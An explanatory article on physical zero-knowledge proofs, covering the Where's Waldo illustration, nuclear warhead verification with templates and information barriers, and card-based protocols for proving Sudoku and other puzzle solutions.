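# Physical zero-knowledge protocols: card proofs, nuclear warhead verification and claims about AI hardware

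## What a zero-knowledge proof is, and what changes when the proof is physical

In a physical zero-knowledge protocol, one party uses objects such as playing cards, sealed envelopes or radiation detectors to convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed the underlying idea in the 1980s for mathematical statements. Since 2012, physicists and computer scientists have tried to apply it to nuclear disarmament, where an inspector needs to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design.

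US–Russian agreements have limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors have counted indirectly, through the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them, as Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. If a treaty also covered weapons in storage or awaiting dismantlement, inspectors would have to verify what is inside a closed container. A measurement good enough to settle that would probably also reveal classified design information, but without one, the owner could put almost anything in the container. In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), Philippe, Barak and Glaser reduce the problem to whether one can convince someone that an object is a nuclear weapon without revealing anything else about it.

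Ordinary proofs don't help here because they tend to show why a claim is true as well as that it is true. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), give the example of proving that a number is not prime. The natural proof is to write down its factors, which reveals them to the other side. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), avoided this by replacing the written proof with an interactive one. In an interactive proof, a prover makes a claim and a verifier checks it by asking questions, some of them chosen at random. The verifier accepts a small chance of error. It needs to trust only its own source of randomness, not the prover, and it doesn't need to know how the prover arrives at its answers.

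### Finding Waldo

A children's puzzle is enough to explain the main definitions. *Where's Waldo?* is a book of crowded pictures, each with the same small character hidden in it. *Applied Kid Cryptography* (Naor, Naor and Reingold, 1999) poses the problem of how Alice, who has found Waldo, can prove it to a sceptical Bob without showing him where Waldo is.

Their low-tech solution uses a sheet of cardboard at least twice the picture's height and width, with a small rectangular hole in the centre. While Bob looks away, Alice lays the sheet over the book with the hole over Waldo. Bob then turns round and sees Waldo. The sheet is large enough to cover the rest of the picture wherever Waldo is, so Bob cannot work out his position from an exposed edge. Alice then covers the hole and pulls the book out from under the sheet while Bob watches, to show that she has not turned to another page.

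Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest prover's true claim with high probability. If Alice knows where Waldo is, she can put the hole over him, and Bob is satisfied. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover tries. The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. Bob checks the page for soundness, because otherwise Alice could use a different picture that she had already solved.

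Soundness is harder to ensure in a second version, in which Alice cuts Waldo out of a photocopy and shows Bob the scrap, because she might have brought a Waldo from a different picture. One remedy in *Applied Kid Cryptography* is to send her into an empty room with the copy, a pair of scissors and a box of matches. Alternatively, Bob can print a random pattern that Alice could not have guessed on the back of the photocopy, then check that the scrap has the same pattern on its back. The pattern has to be regular across the page, because otherwise the back of the scrap would show Bob where Alice had cut. Measures that protect the verifier can easily leak the prover's information, and this also happens in warhead verification.

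A proof is zero-knowledge if, when the claim is true, everything the verifier sees could have been produced without the secret. Cryptographers show this by describing a simulator, a procedure that reproduces what the verifier sees without using the secret. The simulator for Waldo is simple. Bob knows what Waldo looks like, so he can tape a picture of Waldo behind the hole himself. If this looks the same as what Alice showed him, her demonstration cannot have taught him Waldo's location.

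It does not give quite the same view, though, because the rectangle also shows a little of the background. *Applied Kid Cryptography* notes that Bob may learn something about Waldo's immediate surroundings. If he sees the edge of a striped tent, he knows to look near the tents. No simulator could supply that detail without knowing where Waldo is, so the game leaks slightly by the strict definition. Scientific American's *Where's Waldo?* reduces the leak by cutting the hole to the outline of Waldo's face.

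Perfect zero knowledge requires the simulated views to follow exactly the same probability distribution as the real ones. Statistical zero knowledge allows a difference too small to detect from any reasonable number of samples. This allowance matters for real objects because two items built from one blueprint are never identical. The definition of Goldwasser and colleagues also requires the simulation to succeed for a verifier who breaks the rules to extract information.

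### What repetition does

In the game as described, Bob checks both the hole and the page. In many protocols the prover cannot allow both checks, because the two results together would reveal the secret, so the verifier makes only one, chosen at random. A small variation on the Waldo game that is not in the original paper shows how this works.

Alice lays the book under the sheet with a flap over the hole, and Bob tosses a coin. On heads, he lifts the flap and looks for Waldo. On tails, the flap stays shut and Alice pulls out the book so that he can check the page. If Alice has not found Waldo on this page, she can put a different, solved page under the sheet, which passes only on heads. Or she can use the right page and place the hole anywhere, which passes only on tails unless the placement is lucky. Barring that luck, her chance of passing the round is 1/2 either way. Her chance of passing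 every round falls to 1/1024 over ten independent rounds and below one in a billion over thirty.

The simulator for this version guesses how the coin will land and prepares for that result. When the guess is wrong, it discards the round and starts again, so each round it keeps takes two attempts on average. Apart from the patch of background, the rounds it keeps look just like rounds with an honest Alice. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) uses this kind of simulator for a proof about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. Although anyone can fake what Bob sees, the session convinces him because he tossed the coin himself after Alice had laid out the book, and she could not take back a bad round. A film of the session would convince nobody else, since Alice and Bob could have staged it.

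Repetition helps only if a cheater must get lucky again in every round. If Alice has a loose Waldo hidden in the cardboard behind the flap, she can use the right page and pass whether the coin lands heads or tails, so a thousand rounds are no more likely to catch her than one. Some protocols need no repetition because a cheater cannot pass by luck even once. *NP-Completeness and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof of Hotaru Beam* (2026) gives one for a logic puzzle, with a soundness error of zero.

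The test works because the book is already in place when Bob tosses the coin. If Alice could swap pages after seeing the result, she would pass every time. The covered book is a commitment, a choice fixed now and hidden until later. Digital protocols build commitments out of encryption, and physical ones use a face-down card or a sealed envelope. Goldreich and colleagues used commitments to prove that every claim in the class NP, roughly the claims for which a computer can quickly check a written proof, has a zero-knowledge proof. Their result assumes that secure encryption exists or that the parties have some physical means of hiding information.

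The prover might also have tampered with the hidden items from the start. The standard safeguard is cut-and-choose, in which the prover prepares several hidden items, the verifier opens a random selection, and they use the rest unopened. Suppose Alice brings ten sealed folders, each supposed to hold a photocopy of the right page. Bob opens nine of his choosing, and the tenth goes under the sheet. If she has doctored exactly one, Bob misses it with probability 1/10; if she has doctored more, he is certain to find at least one. The Waldo proof doesn't need this method, because Bob may see the page anyway, but it is useful when the unopened item has to stay secret. In an example from Glaser and colleagues, Alice puts marbles in ten pairs of buckets, with the same random number in both buckets of a pair. Bob counts the marbles in nine pairs. He can then be fairly confident that the tenth pair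 matches too, and since he never learned its number, Alice can use it to mask another quantity she wants to hide.

### Two meanings of "physical"

The Waldo demonstration uses physical means to prove a claim about an image rather than a particular physical object, so any copy of the picture would do. In *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties*, Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014) point out that "physical zero-knowledge" had until then meant carrying out a logical task with scissors, cards or envelopes. For example, Pinkas, Gradwohl and colleagues presented card protocols for Sudoku in *Cryptographic and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems for Solutions of Sudoku Puzzles* (2007) so that people could run them without a computer. Fisch and colleagues instead used the phrase to mean a proof that a particular object has a particular physical property.

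The two kinds of proof differ in what the prover has that the verifier lacks. Alice knows where Waldo is, while Bob can study the page for as long as he likes but has not found him yet. The owner of a warhead may need no special knowledge, only control over access to the object and the instruments. An inspector with unrestricted access could open the container and look. Cheating by force is therefore always possible. A verifier who breaks a seal learns the secret, but everyone knows who broke it. Fisch and colleagues deal with force by considering only adversaries who want to avoid being caught.

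One of their small examples has most of the features of a warhead inspection. Alice wants to prove that a solution is acidic without revealing how acidic it is. She uses litmus paper, which changes colour in acid. Bob first tries her paper in solutions he knows to be acidic or basic, to make sure it works. After the test they destroy the paper completely, since Bob might otherwise examine traces of the solution left on it.

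A verifier can check a claim about a physical object only by measuring it, and a protocol cannot make up for a measurement that misses the relevant difference. Philippe and colleagues describe a way to compare radiographs, which are images made by passing X-rays or neutrons through an object. They state that both sides must agree that two significantly different objects cannot produce the same radiograph. If they could, the inspector would accept a fake whose radiograph matched, even if both parties followed every step correctly.

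### Host, inspector and the equipment between them

In a warhead inspection, the host is the prover and the inspector is the verifier. Under a treaty between two nuclear powers, each side takes both roles in turn, so each has an interest in tests that are hard to fool and leak nothing.

There are two established ways to decide whether an object counts as a warhead. In the attribute approach, the parties agree on a list of properties and thresholds. A Russian system built with American support tested for the presence of plutonium, a mass above 2 kilograms, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. This approach is attractive because the list contains nothing secret. But Kane, Lemley and colleagues argued in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (2000) that warhead designs vary so much that ranges wide enough to admit all of them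 would also admit lumps of nuclear material that are not weapons. Because the host knows the thresholds, it also knows exactly what a fake would need to pass. Even these properties are not simple to measure. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) assessed the available techniques by how well they characterise an item whose layout the inspector does not fully know.

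The template approach compares the inspected item with a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. The two sides don't have to negotiate what a warhead weighs or how large its parts are, so the tolerances can be much tighter, and the comparison can use features such as internal dimensions that no state would agree to publish. Most zero-knowledge proposals build on this approach. However, a match shows only that two objects are alike, so if the reference item is a dummy, the inspector will accept other dummies as genuine. Yan and Glaser call establishing the authenticity of this reference item, the "golden warhead", the most fundamental challenge of the method. One suggestion is to pick it at random from weapons deployed on missiles, since a state presumably does not arm its missiles with fakes.

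Either approach involves data that the host will not show. The traditional solution is an information barrier, equipment that measures the secret data but shows the inspector only a result such as a green or a red light. Both sides then have to trust the equipment, for opposite reasons. Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), defines the two tasks. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the device is safe to use and will not reveal sensitive information. Authentication is the process by which the inspector gains confidence that its readings are correct and complete. (Usage varies. PNNL, a US national laboratory, warns that the International Atomic Energy Agency applies "authentication" to data, and many papers also speak of authenticating the warhead itself.)

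Certification and authentication conflict because whoever last had the device alone could have altered it. For that reason, Brotz counts even shop-bought equipment as host-provided if the host kept it before the inspection. According to Philippe and colleagues, people who have worked on barriers usually conclude that the host would supply them in practice. That makes certification fairly easy and authentication extremely difficult, since the inspector has to rule out a hidden switch that turns the light green.

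In principle, a barrier that both sides trusted would already be a zero-knowledge proof, because it would act as an honest third party who looks at the warhead and says yes or no. Newer zero-knowledge protocols try to do without that third party by never recording the secret data. The inspector can then examine the full output of a fairly simple detector instead of one bit from a complicated machine. This makes certification much easier but helps less with authentication, because an inspector looking at a featureless result still has to know that a relevant measurement took place, as Marleau (2015) pointed out in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*.

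### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all of this. A mathematical proof can establish completeness, soundness and zero knowledge for every possible strategy within its model, but it cannot show that real cards or detectors behave as the model assumes. Simulations can test whether a measurement would expose a given fake, including fakes too dangerous or too secret to build, but they cover only the physics and the fakes that somebody thought to include. A laboratory test includes real noise and misalignment, though its result holds for the objects tested and may not carry over to a warhead. An attempt to recover the secret proves a leak if it succeeds, but a failure shows only that one method did not work. Inspection exercises can reveal whether people manage to follow the procedure and keep track of the objects, which no proof addresses, but exercises with a team that follows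 the rules provide little evidence about a state determined to cheat. Design studies, the kind of evidence that exists for AI hardware, can identify what would have to be built and which assumptions it would need, but not whether it would work.

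## Mathematical proof: showing that a Sudoku is solved with a deck of cards

A Sudoku is a square grid, usually nine cells by nine, with numbers printed in some of the cells. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, every column and every block (one of the grid's nine 3×3 squares) contains each number from 1 to 9 exactly once. Checking a finished grid is easy, so the theorem of Goldreich and colleagues already guarantees that a zero-knowledge proof exists. But that proof requires translating the puzzle into a different problem, such as colouring a graph, which adds steps that a layperson could not follow. Pinkas and colleagues wanted a direct proof whose correctness the players could see for themselves.

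A direct proof can be slow, as in a version with locked boxes described on the blog Computational Complexity. Alice, who has the solution, secretly renames the numbers. Every 1 might become a 2, for example, and every 2 an 8. She locks each cell's new number in its own box. Bob may then open one row, one column, one block, or all the boxes on the printed cells, which gives him 28 choices. If Alice has no solution, at least one of these choices would expose her, so he catches her with probability at least 1/28. Repeating this for 150 rounds, each with a new renaming, brings her chance of escaping below 0.5%. One reader of the blog estimated that this would take about 12 hours.

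### The protocol on a 4×4 grid

The card protocol of Pinkas and colleagues is much quicker because Bob checks every row, column and block in each run. It is easiest to follow on a small grid with the numbers 1 to 4 and four 2×2 blocks. Here is a made-up example, with the printed numbers in bold and Alice's solution in the other cells.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
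| Row 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | **4** | 1 | **2** |
| Row 3 | 2 | **1** | **4** | 3 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

1. Alice lays three cards on every cell, all showing that cell's number. On the printed cells she lays them face up, so that Bob can check them, and on the others face down. This takes 48 cards with identical backs, twelve of each number.
2. Each cell belongs to one row, one column and one block. For every cell, Bob decides at random which of its three cards goes to the row, which to the column and which to the block.
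3. They turn the face-up cards over, and Alice gathers all the cards into twelve packets of four, one packet for each row, column and block.
4. She shuffles each packet separately and hands it to Bob.
5. Bob turns over every card. He accepts if each packet contains 1, 2, 3 and 4 once.

An honest Alice always passes, and Bob learns nothing about her solution from the packets. The packet for row 3, for example, starts in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, but after the shuffle all 24 orders are equally likely. Bob sees the four numbers in a random order, and he already knew that an honest packet would contain them.

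To prove that the protocol is zero-knowledge, Pinkas and colleagues describe a simulator that can swap cards without Bob noticing, as someone editing a film of the session could. It therefore doesn't need to guess and discard rounds, as in the Waldo game. The simulator lays arbitrary cards on the blank cells, lets Bob assign them however he likes, then collects and shuffles the packets. Just before handing them over, it replaces each packet with one containing one card of each number in random order. Bob sees exactly what an honest Alice would have shown him. The argument doesn't require Bob to assign the cards at random, so he gains nothing by following a plan.

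The protocol also shows that Alice has a solution, not merely that one exists, which makes it what cryptographers call a proof of knowledge. If she can pass with high probability, anyone who turned over her cards as soon as she had laid them could read a solution off the grid.

### How Alice could cheat

If Alice has no solution and puts three cards with the same number on every cell, at least one packet will be wrong and Bob will notice. To have any chance of fooling him, she must put cards with different numbers on some cells, so that a cell can count as one number in its row and another in its column.

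Suppose her grid is the one above except that row 4 begins 3, 4 instead of 4, 3. (She would notice the mistake on a board this small, but on a large one she might be unable to fix it.) Her rows and blocks are all correct, but column 1 has two 3s and no 4, and column 2 has two 4s and no 3. To hide this, she lays 3, 3, 4 on the first cell of row 2 and 4, 4, 3 on the second cell of row 4. If Bob sends the odd 4 to column 1 and the odd 3 to column 2, every packet contains each number once. These two events are independent and each has probability 1/3, so her cheating goes undetected with probability 1/9.

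Pinkas and colleagues prove that she cannot do better. They first prove a weaker bound. They consider any cell whose three cards are not all equal, after Bob has assigned the cards from every other cell. One of its cards differs from the other two. She can escape detection only if exactly one of the three incomplete packets needs that card and Bob puts it there. He does so with probability 1/3, so the soundness error is at most 1/3.

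The bound of 1/9 follows from counting the cards. Twelve complete packets need twelve cards of each number. A cell with three equal cards contributes either three cards of a given number or none. If only one cell were unequal, the totals could not all be twelve, and Bob would certainly notice. Alice therefore has to cheat on at least two cells, and she escapes detection only if Bob's choices on both happen to favour her. The paper's appendix shows that the bound still holds when the two cells share a row, column or block, where the two choices might have interacted in her favour.

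Each run of the protocol on a full-size board takes 243 cards and 27 shuffles. The cards from 1 to 9 in seven standard packs are enough. Three runs reduce the soundness error to 1/729, which is lower than after 150 rounds with the boxes. Seven runs, or 189 shuffles, bring it below one in a million. In *Only Two Shuffles Perform Card-Based Zero-Knowledge Proof for Sudoku of Any Size*, Tanaka, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) give the total as 3nℓ shuffles, where n is the width of the board and ℓ, the security parameter, is the number of runs.

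### Pooled packets, scissors and scratch cards

Pinkas and colleagues found even 27 shuffles "a bit much" and also give a version with fewer. Bob marks each packet with a random number from 0 to c − 1. Alice sets aside the packets marked 0 and combines the rest into pools, one for each mark. She shuffles each pool, which takes c − 1 shuffles in total. Bob then checks that each digit from 1 to 9 appears in a pool once for every packet in it.

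The trouble is that errors in two packets can cancel out. With the faulty grid from before, Alice could lay equal cards everywhere and hope that the packets for columns 1 and 2 get the same mark. Together they have two of each number, so the pool looks perfect. The soundness error rises to 1/9 + 8/(9c), or 5/9 if there is only one shuffle. (The paper's text gives 4/9 for that case, but this is the chance of catching a cheat.)

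Another variant needs no cards. Alice writes her solution on a printed copy of the puzzle and keeps that side hidden. Bob chooses rows, columns or blocks. If he chooses rows, she cuts the sheet into rows and each row into cells, shuffles the cells within each row, and hands them over for him to check. Without a solution, she must fail at least one of his three choices, so the soundness error is at most 2/3. In a talk on the work, Pinkas and colleagues listed a version with the same error that takes 81 cards, one per cell, and nine shuffles.

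In the scissors version, Bob cannot tell where the printed numbers were once the cells of a row are cut apart. Alice could therefore cheat by solving a different puzzle that has the same printed numbers in each row but in other positions. To prevent this, she must also write each printed number on the back of its cell, and Bob checks the back of the sheet before she starts cutting.

It takes six sheets to bring a cheat's chance of passing below the 1/9 of a single run with cards. The players can save some work by using a different colour of paper for each sheet, dividing the sheets at random among rows, columns and blocks, and cutting each pile in one go. The colours let Bob check every sheet separately. If the players use only one colour and mix the pieces, errors on different sheets can cancel out, as they do in pooled packets. Pinkas and colleagues show that a cheat's chance of passing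 with k sheets can then shrink only like 1/√k, instead of (2/3)^k.

The soundness error disappears if the players can make three copies of Alice's solution guaranteed to be identical, because Bob can then use one copy for the rows, one for the columns and one for the blocks. A photocopier could make them, but Bob has to trust it to copy faithfully, and Alice has to trust that Bob cannot see the copies. Pinkas and colleagues also suggest that a newspaper could print scratch cards in connected sets of three, each set with a tear-off title card showing the number under all three coatings. Bob then has to trust the printer, and the sets must be impossible to forge.

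Their last method needs no outside party. Alice prepares a round scratch card for each cell, with a colour in place of the number, and Bob cuts each card into three equal parts wherever he likes. If she has coloured one third differently, he will miss it only if he cuts exactly along its borders. The method relies on the players being able to see a second colour on a piece when they scratch it, but not the small differences in shape that would show which pieces came from the same card.

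### One card for all three checks

In *数独に対する物理的ゼロ知識証明*, a set of slides on physical proofs for Sudoku, 安部 (Abe, 2024) says the error in the original protocol arises because Alice can put different numbers on one cell. Sasaki, Mizuki and Sone (2018) removed this error without scratch cards or a copier in *Card-Based Zero-Knowledge Proof for Sudoku*. In their version that needs the fewest cards, Alice places one card on each cell, and Bob uses it for all three checks.

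They have to shuffle a row to check it, but shuffling destroys the order they still need to check the columns. They use a set of helper cards to restore that order. In the example, row 3 lies face down as 2, 1, 4, 3, and they check it as follows.

1. The players put helper cards numbered 1 to 4 in order below the row and turn them face down.
2. They put each card into an envelope together with its helper and shuffle the four envelopes.
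3. They turn over the row's cards but not the helpers, and Bob checks that he sees each number once.
4. They turn the cards face down again and shuffle the envelopes a second time.
5. They turn over only the helpers and sort the pairs into the helpers' order. The row now lies as it did at the start, still face down.

The shuffle in step 4 is essential. Without it, Bob could remember which envelope had the 4 in it and then learn from the helper that it came from the third cell.

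Since the row check and the column check use the same card, Alice cannot give them different numbers. Any grid that breaks a rule fails, so a single run is enough. A full-size board takes 90 cards and 45 shuffles. Each row and column needs two shuffles, but each block needs only one because nobody has to restore the blocks at the end.

Later designs involved a trade-off between cards and shuffles. In *Two Standard Decks of Playing Cards are Sufficient for a ZKP*, Ruangwises (2021) pointed out that the 90 cards include nine identical copies of every number, so the players would have to buy nine identical decks. Ruangwises's protocol uses two ordinary decks, including the jokers, but needs 322 shuffles.

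Tanaka and Mizuki (2023) considered that too many for people to carry out. Their paper, *Two UNO Decks Efficiently Perform Zero-Knowledge Proof for Sudoku*, uses coloured cards to reduce the number to 16. Alice lays yellow cards in the top three blocks, red in the middle three and blue in the bottom three. Rows 1, 4 and 7 can then go into one shuffle, because the colours still tell Bob which row each card came from. This also prevents errors in different rows from cancelling out, which could happen when Alice pooled plain packets.

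### Two shuffles for a board of any size

Tanaka and colleagues extend this labelling. Next to the card with each cell's number, Alice lays three more cards that show the cell's row, column and block. The block cards come from a different suit, say hearts, and all the others are clubs. In the 4×4 example, if we count the blocks from left to right and top to bottom, the first cell of row 3 has a 2 of clubs for its number, a 3 of clubs for its row, an ace of clubs for its column and a 3 of hearts for its block.

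The players turn all the cards face down, put each cell's pile of four cards into an envelope, and shuffle the sixteen envelopes. They then turn over the first and last card of each pile, which show the cell's number and block. Bob sorts the piles by block and checks that every block has each number once. From the pile in the example he learns that there is a 2 somewhere in block 3, which is true of any solution.

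The one remaining shuffle must be used to check both the rows and the columns. If Bob saw a number together with both its row and its column, he could read off the solution, so he needs two copies of each number, one for each check. The block cards are no longer needed for the blocks and can serve as the second copies, since these sixteen hearts include each number four times, as a complete grid does. The players take them away and add to each pile the heart that matches its face-up number. They do this in the open, so Alice has no opportunity to make the copy differ from the original.

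They turn everything face down again and split each pile in two. One half has the number and its row, and the other has the column and the copied number. They shuffle all 32 halves together and then turn over every card. Two clubs show a number and its row, while a club and a heart show a column and its number. Bob checks that every row and every column is complete. He has seen that row 3, column 1 and block 3 each contain a 2, but he cannot tell whether these 2s came from the same cell.

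A simulator for this protocol lists every combination of number and block in random order, then every combination of number and row shuffled together with every combination of column and number. These lists have the same probability distribution as what Bob sees when Alice is honest, so the protocol is perfectly zero-knowledge. It also has zero soundness error.

This method needs 4n² cards, or 324 on a full-size board, while the method that restores each row needs 90. Tanaka and colleagues also give a simpler version with three shuffles, in which the players check the blocks, columns and rows one after another and remove a label each time.

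| Protocol for a 9×9 board | Cards | Shuffles | Soundness error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinkas and colleagues, one run | 243 | 27 | 1/9 |
| Sasaki and colleagues, fewest cards | 90 | 45 | 0 |
| Ruangwises, two standard decks | 108 | 322 | 0 |
| Tanaka and Mizuki | 117 | 16 | 0 |
| Tanaka and colleagues, simpler version | 324 | 3 | 0 |
| Tanaka and colleagues, two-shuffle version | 324 | 2 | 0 |

Designers care about the number of shuffles because it largely determines how long a session takes, and because both players must be satisfied that each shuffle was fair. Tanaka and colleagues tried their three-shuffle version with UNO cards and plastic sleeves, and it took about 20 minutes. That was one demonstration by its designers, but it suggests that two patient people could complete the proof in an evening.

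They don't say how long the two-shuffle version takes, and it may not be any faster. Its shuffles involve 81 and then 162 envelopes, 243 in total, which is the same as three shuffles of 81. The 45 shuffles of Sasaki and colleagues involve only nine items each, or 405 in total. Going from 45 shuffles to two therefore reduces the number of items to handle by only about 40%.

### Down to one shuffle

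Tanaka and colleagues leave open whether one shuffle of this kind could be enough. Others have managed with one shuffle by having Bob help lay out the cards. Ono, Ruangwises and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach in *Single-Shuffle Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof for Sudoku Using Interactive Inputs*, and Abe sets out the steps. For each row, the players assemble cards numbered 1 to 9 in full view. Alice then places them face down, one on each cell, without letting Bob see which goes where. The row must therefore contain each number once. They do the same for the columns, which puts a second card on every cell. Finally, they shuffle the nine pairs within each block and turn all the cards over. Bob checks that every block contains each number and that the two cards in each pair match.

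This method takes only 162 cards, but Alice must make 18 secret placements, and it has a single shuffle only if nine consecutive shuffles, one for each block, are counted as one. Sugano and Tochikubo (2025), in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof with a Single Shuffle for Sudoku*, object to that way of counting. They put each pair of cards into a sleeve in one of three colours, with a sticker in one of three colours. Each block has its own combination of sleeve and sticker, so all 81 pairs can be shuffled together. They concede that the method is not very efficient because of the stickers and the repeated placements. 佐々木 and 品川 (Sasaki and Shinagawa, 2024), in *対話的入力を用いたパイルスクランブルシャッフル1回の数独に対する物理ゼロ知識証明*, had also used secret placements and only one shuffle, but needed 243 cards.

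When Alice places the cards secretly in the method of Ono and colleagues, Bob also has to make sure that they are the cards he saw, because the rows and columns are right only if they are. If she can swap some of them for cards from her sleeve, she can lay out a grid in which every block is complete and every pair matches but the rows are wrong, and Bob will accept it. The two-shuffle protocol doesn't need this precaution. Alice can put any numbers on the blank cells, because Bob checks all the rows, columns and blocks afterwards.

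## Mathematical proof: what else cards can prove, and what the proofs assume

In Sudoku, the players can check every rule by shuffling a set of cards and looking at them. For most other claims, they have to calculate with cards that stay face down. Bert den Boer showed how to do this in 1989 with the five-card trick, which tells two people whether they both said yes. Someone who said no does not find out what the other person said. *Foundations for Actively Secure Card-Based Cryptography* (Koch and Walzer, 2021) gives the example of two people who want to know whether they are attracted to each other, without embarrassment if only one is.

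### The five-card trick

Alice and Bob each have a red card and a black card, and a fifth card, also black, lies face down between them. All five have identical backs. Alice puts her cards face down to its left, red first for yes and black first for no. Bob puts his face down to its right, black first for yes and red first for no.

| Alice | Bob | Cards from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | R B B B R |
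| Yes | No | R B B R B |
| No | Yes | B R B B R |
| No | No | B R B R B |

Bending the row into a circle puts the last card next to the first. If both said yes, the red cards are neighbours. In the other three cases, one black card separates them on one side and two on the other, so these three arrangements are rotations of each other.

The players stack the cards and make a random cut, repeatedly moving some cards from one end of the pile to the other until nobody knows how far the order has rotated. Then they turn all the cards over. If both said yes, they see RBBBR, RRBBB, BRRBB, BBRRB or BBBRR. Otherwise they see RBBRB, BRBBR, RBRBB, BRBRB or BBRBR, each with probability 1/5 whichever of the three cases they started from. If Alice said yes, she can work out Bob's answer from the result, but this is true of any method that gives the right result.

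The middle card is essential because, without it, two yeses would give RBBR and two noes BRRB, which are rotations of each other. *Cyclic Equalizability of Words and Its Application to Card-Based Cryptography* (2025) generalises this to the problem of when inserting the same symbols into different sequences can make them rotations of each other.

### Calculating with hidden cards

The five-card trick reveals its answer, so the players cannot use it in a further hidden step. For longer calculations, they encode each bit as a pair of face-down cards, with ♣♥ for 0 and ♥♣ for 1. Swapping the two cards flips the bit without revealing it.

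In 2009, Mizuki and Sone found a way to combine two such pairs and keep the answer hidden. The answer is 1 if Alice's and Bob's bits are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues set out the steps in *Secure Implementations of a Random Bisection Cut*.

1. Alice and Bob each lay down a pair for their bit. They add a third pair, ♣♥, which stands for 0, and turn it face down.
2. They make two bundles of three cards. One has Alice's first card on top of the 0, and the other has her second card on top of Bob's pair.
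3. They shuffle the two bundles until nobody knows which is which. This is a random bisection cut.
4. They turn over the top card of each bundle. The pair under the ♣ is the answer, still face down.

If Alice's bit is 0, her ♣ comes first and lies on the 0, which is the right answer whatever Bob chose. If her bit is 1, her ♣ comes second and lies on Bob's pair, and the right answer is Bob's bit. After the shuffle, the ♣ is equally likely to be on either bundle, so its position reveals nothing.

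Most card protocols use one of four basic shuffles.

| Shuffle | Possible outcomes | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Scramble | Any order of the cards | Mix them on the table |
| Random cut | Any rotation of the cards | Cut the pile repeatedly |
| Pile-scramble shuffle | Any order of equal piles, with the order inside each pile unchanged | Put each pile in an envelope and mix the envelopes |
| Random pile cut | Any rotation of equal piles, with the order inside each pile unchanged | Stack the envelopes and cut the stack |

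With two piles, the last two shuffles are the same, and this shuffle is called a random bisection cut. *A Complexity Hierarchy of Shuffles in Card-Based Protocols* (Ono and Ruangwises, 2026) ranks shuffles by how hard they are to perform and to check. A scramble is easiest because every outcome is allowed, so the other participants only have to see that the cards are moving. With a random cut, they must check that the person shuffling only rotates the pile. Shuffling piles usually takes extra equipment, such as envelopes or rubber bands.

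They also prove that several easier shuffles cannot always replace a harder one. For example, no series of scrambles can reproduce a random cut of three cards, which has three equally likely outcomes. Scrambling all three cards makes all six orders possible, and no later step can undo this. Scrambling only two cards at a time gives probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4 or 3/8, but never 1/3.

### Every claim in NP

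The two operations above, together with copying a bit, are enough to carry out any calculation on bits, and there are card protocols for copying too. Cards can therefore prove any claim in NP. Alice lays out her written proof as face-down pairs, one for each bit. The players then carry out the checking procedure on the hidden pairs and turn over only the last pair, which shows whether the proof is correct. *Card-Based Computation in the Virtual Player Simulation Model* (Ruangwises, 2026) reports a method that evaluates any yes-or-no function of n bits with only 2n + 6 cards, and another that needs only one shuffle.

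Even so, researchers keep designing separate protocols for individual puzzles. *Printing Protocol* (2023) lists 25 kinds of pencil puzzle that already had their own protocols. The general method works in principle, but Lafourcade, Miyahara and colleagues (2021), in *How to construct physical zero-knowledge proofs for puzzles with a "single loop" condition*, considered it infeasible for the puzzles they studied because the checking procedure could be very large and complicated. A direct protocol is also easier to follow, as with Sudoku. *NP-Completeness and Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Zeiger* (2024) adds that with cards, onlookers can see that the prover is following the steps, which is hard to arrange on a computer.

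Many puzzle rules concern only a few cells at a time, and protocols can often reuse the methods for checking these rules. *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proof for Numberlink Puzzle and k Vertex-Disjoint Paths Problem* (2020) gives three examples from earlier protocols: methods for showing that a list contains every number, that a particular number is the largest in its list, and that a given number appears in a list.

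### Loops and connected shapes

Some rules concern the whole board. In Slitherlink, the solver joins dots on a grid to form a single closed loop, and a number in a square is the count of its sides that the loop uses. The players can check each number separately, but two separate loops might satisfy all the numbers and look normal at every dot.

Lafourcade and colleagues get around this by starting with one large loop that both players can see. They represent each possible line by a face-down pair of cards, which encodes 1 for a line and 0 for a gap. Alice then changes the loop into her solution in small hidden steps. In each step she reverses the four sides of one square, so that lines become gaps and gaps become lines. If the loop ran along one side of the square, it now runs along the other three and is still one loop.

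This would go wrong if the square had lines on two opposite sides and gaps on the other two, because reversing it could split the loop. Reversing an empty square would create a second loop. Alice must therefore show that the step is safe without revealing which lines are there. In every safe case, at least one gap is opposite a line. She secretly picks such a gap, and Bob looks only at that side and the one opposite. A separate check ensures that no dot has four lines, so the loop cannot touch itself.

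Alice uses the chosen pile protocol to pick a pair secretly. She puts a face-down marker with each pile, ♥ for the one she wants and ♣ for the rest. The players add a second row of markers, with the ♥ at the first pile, and rotate all the piles by a random amount. When they turn over Alice's markers, Bob sees which pile she picked but not where it came from. Afterwards they rotate the piles again and use the second row to restore the original order.

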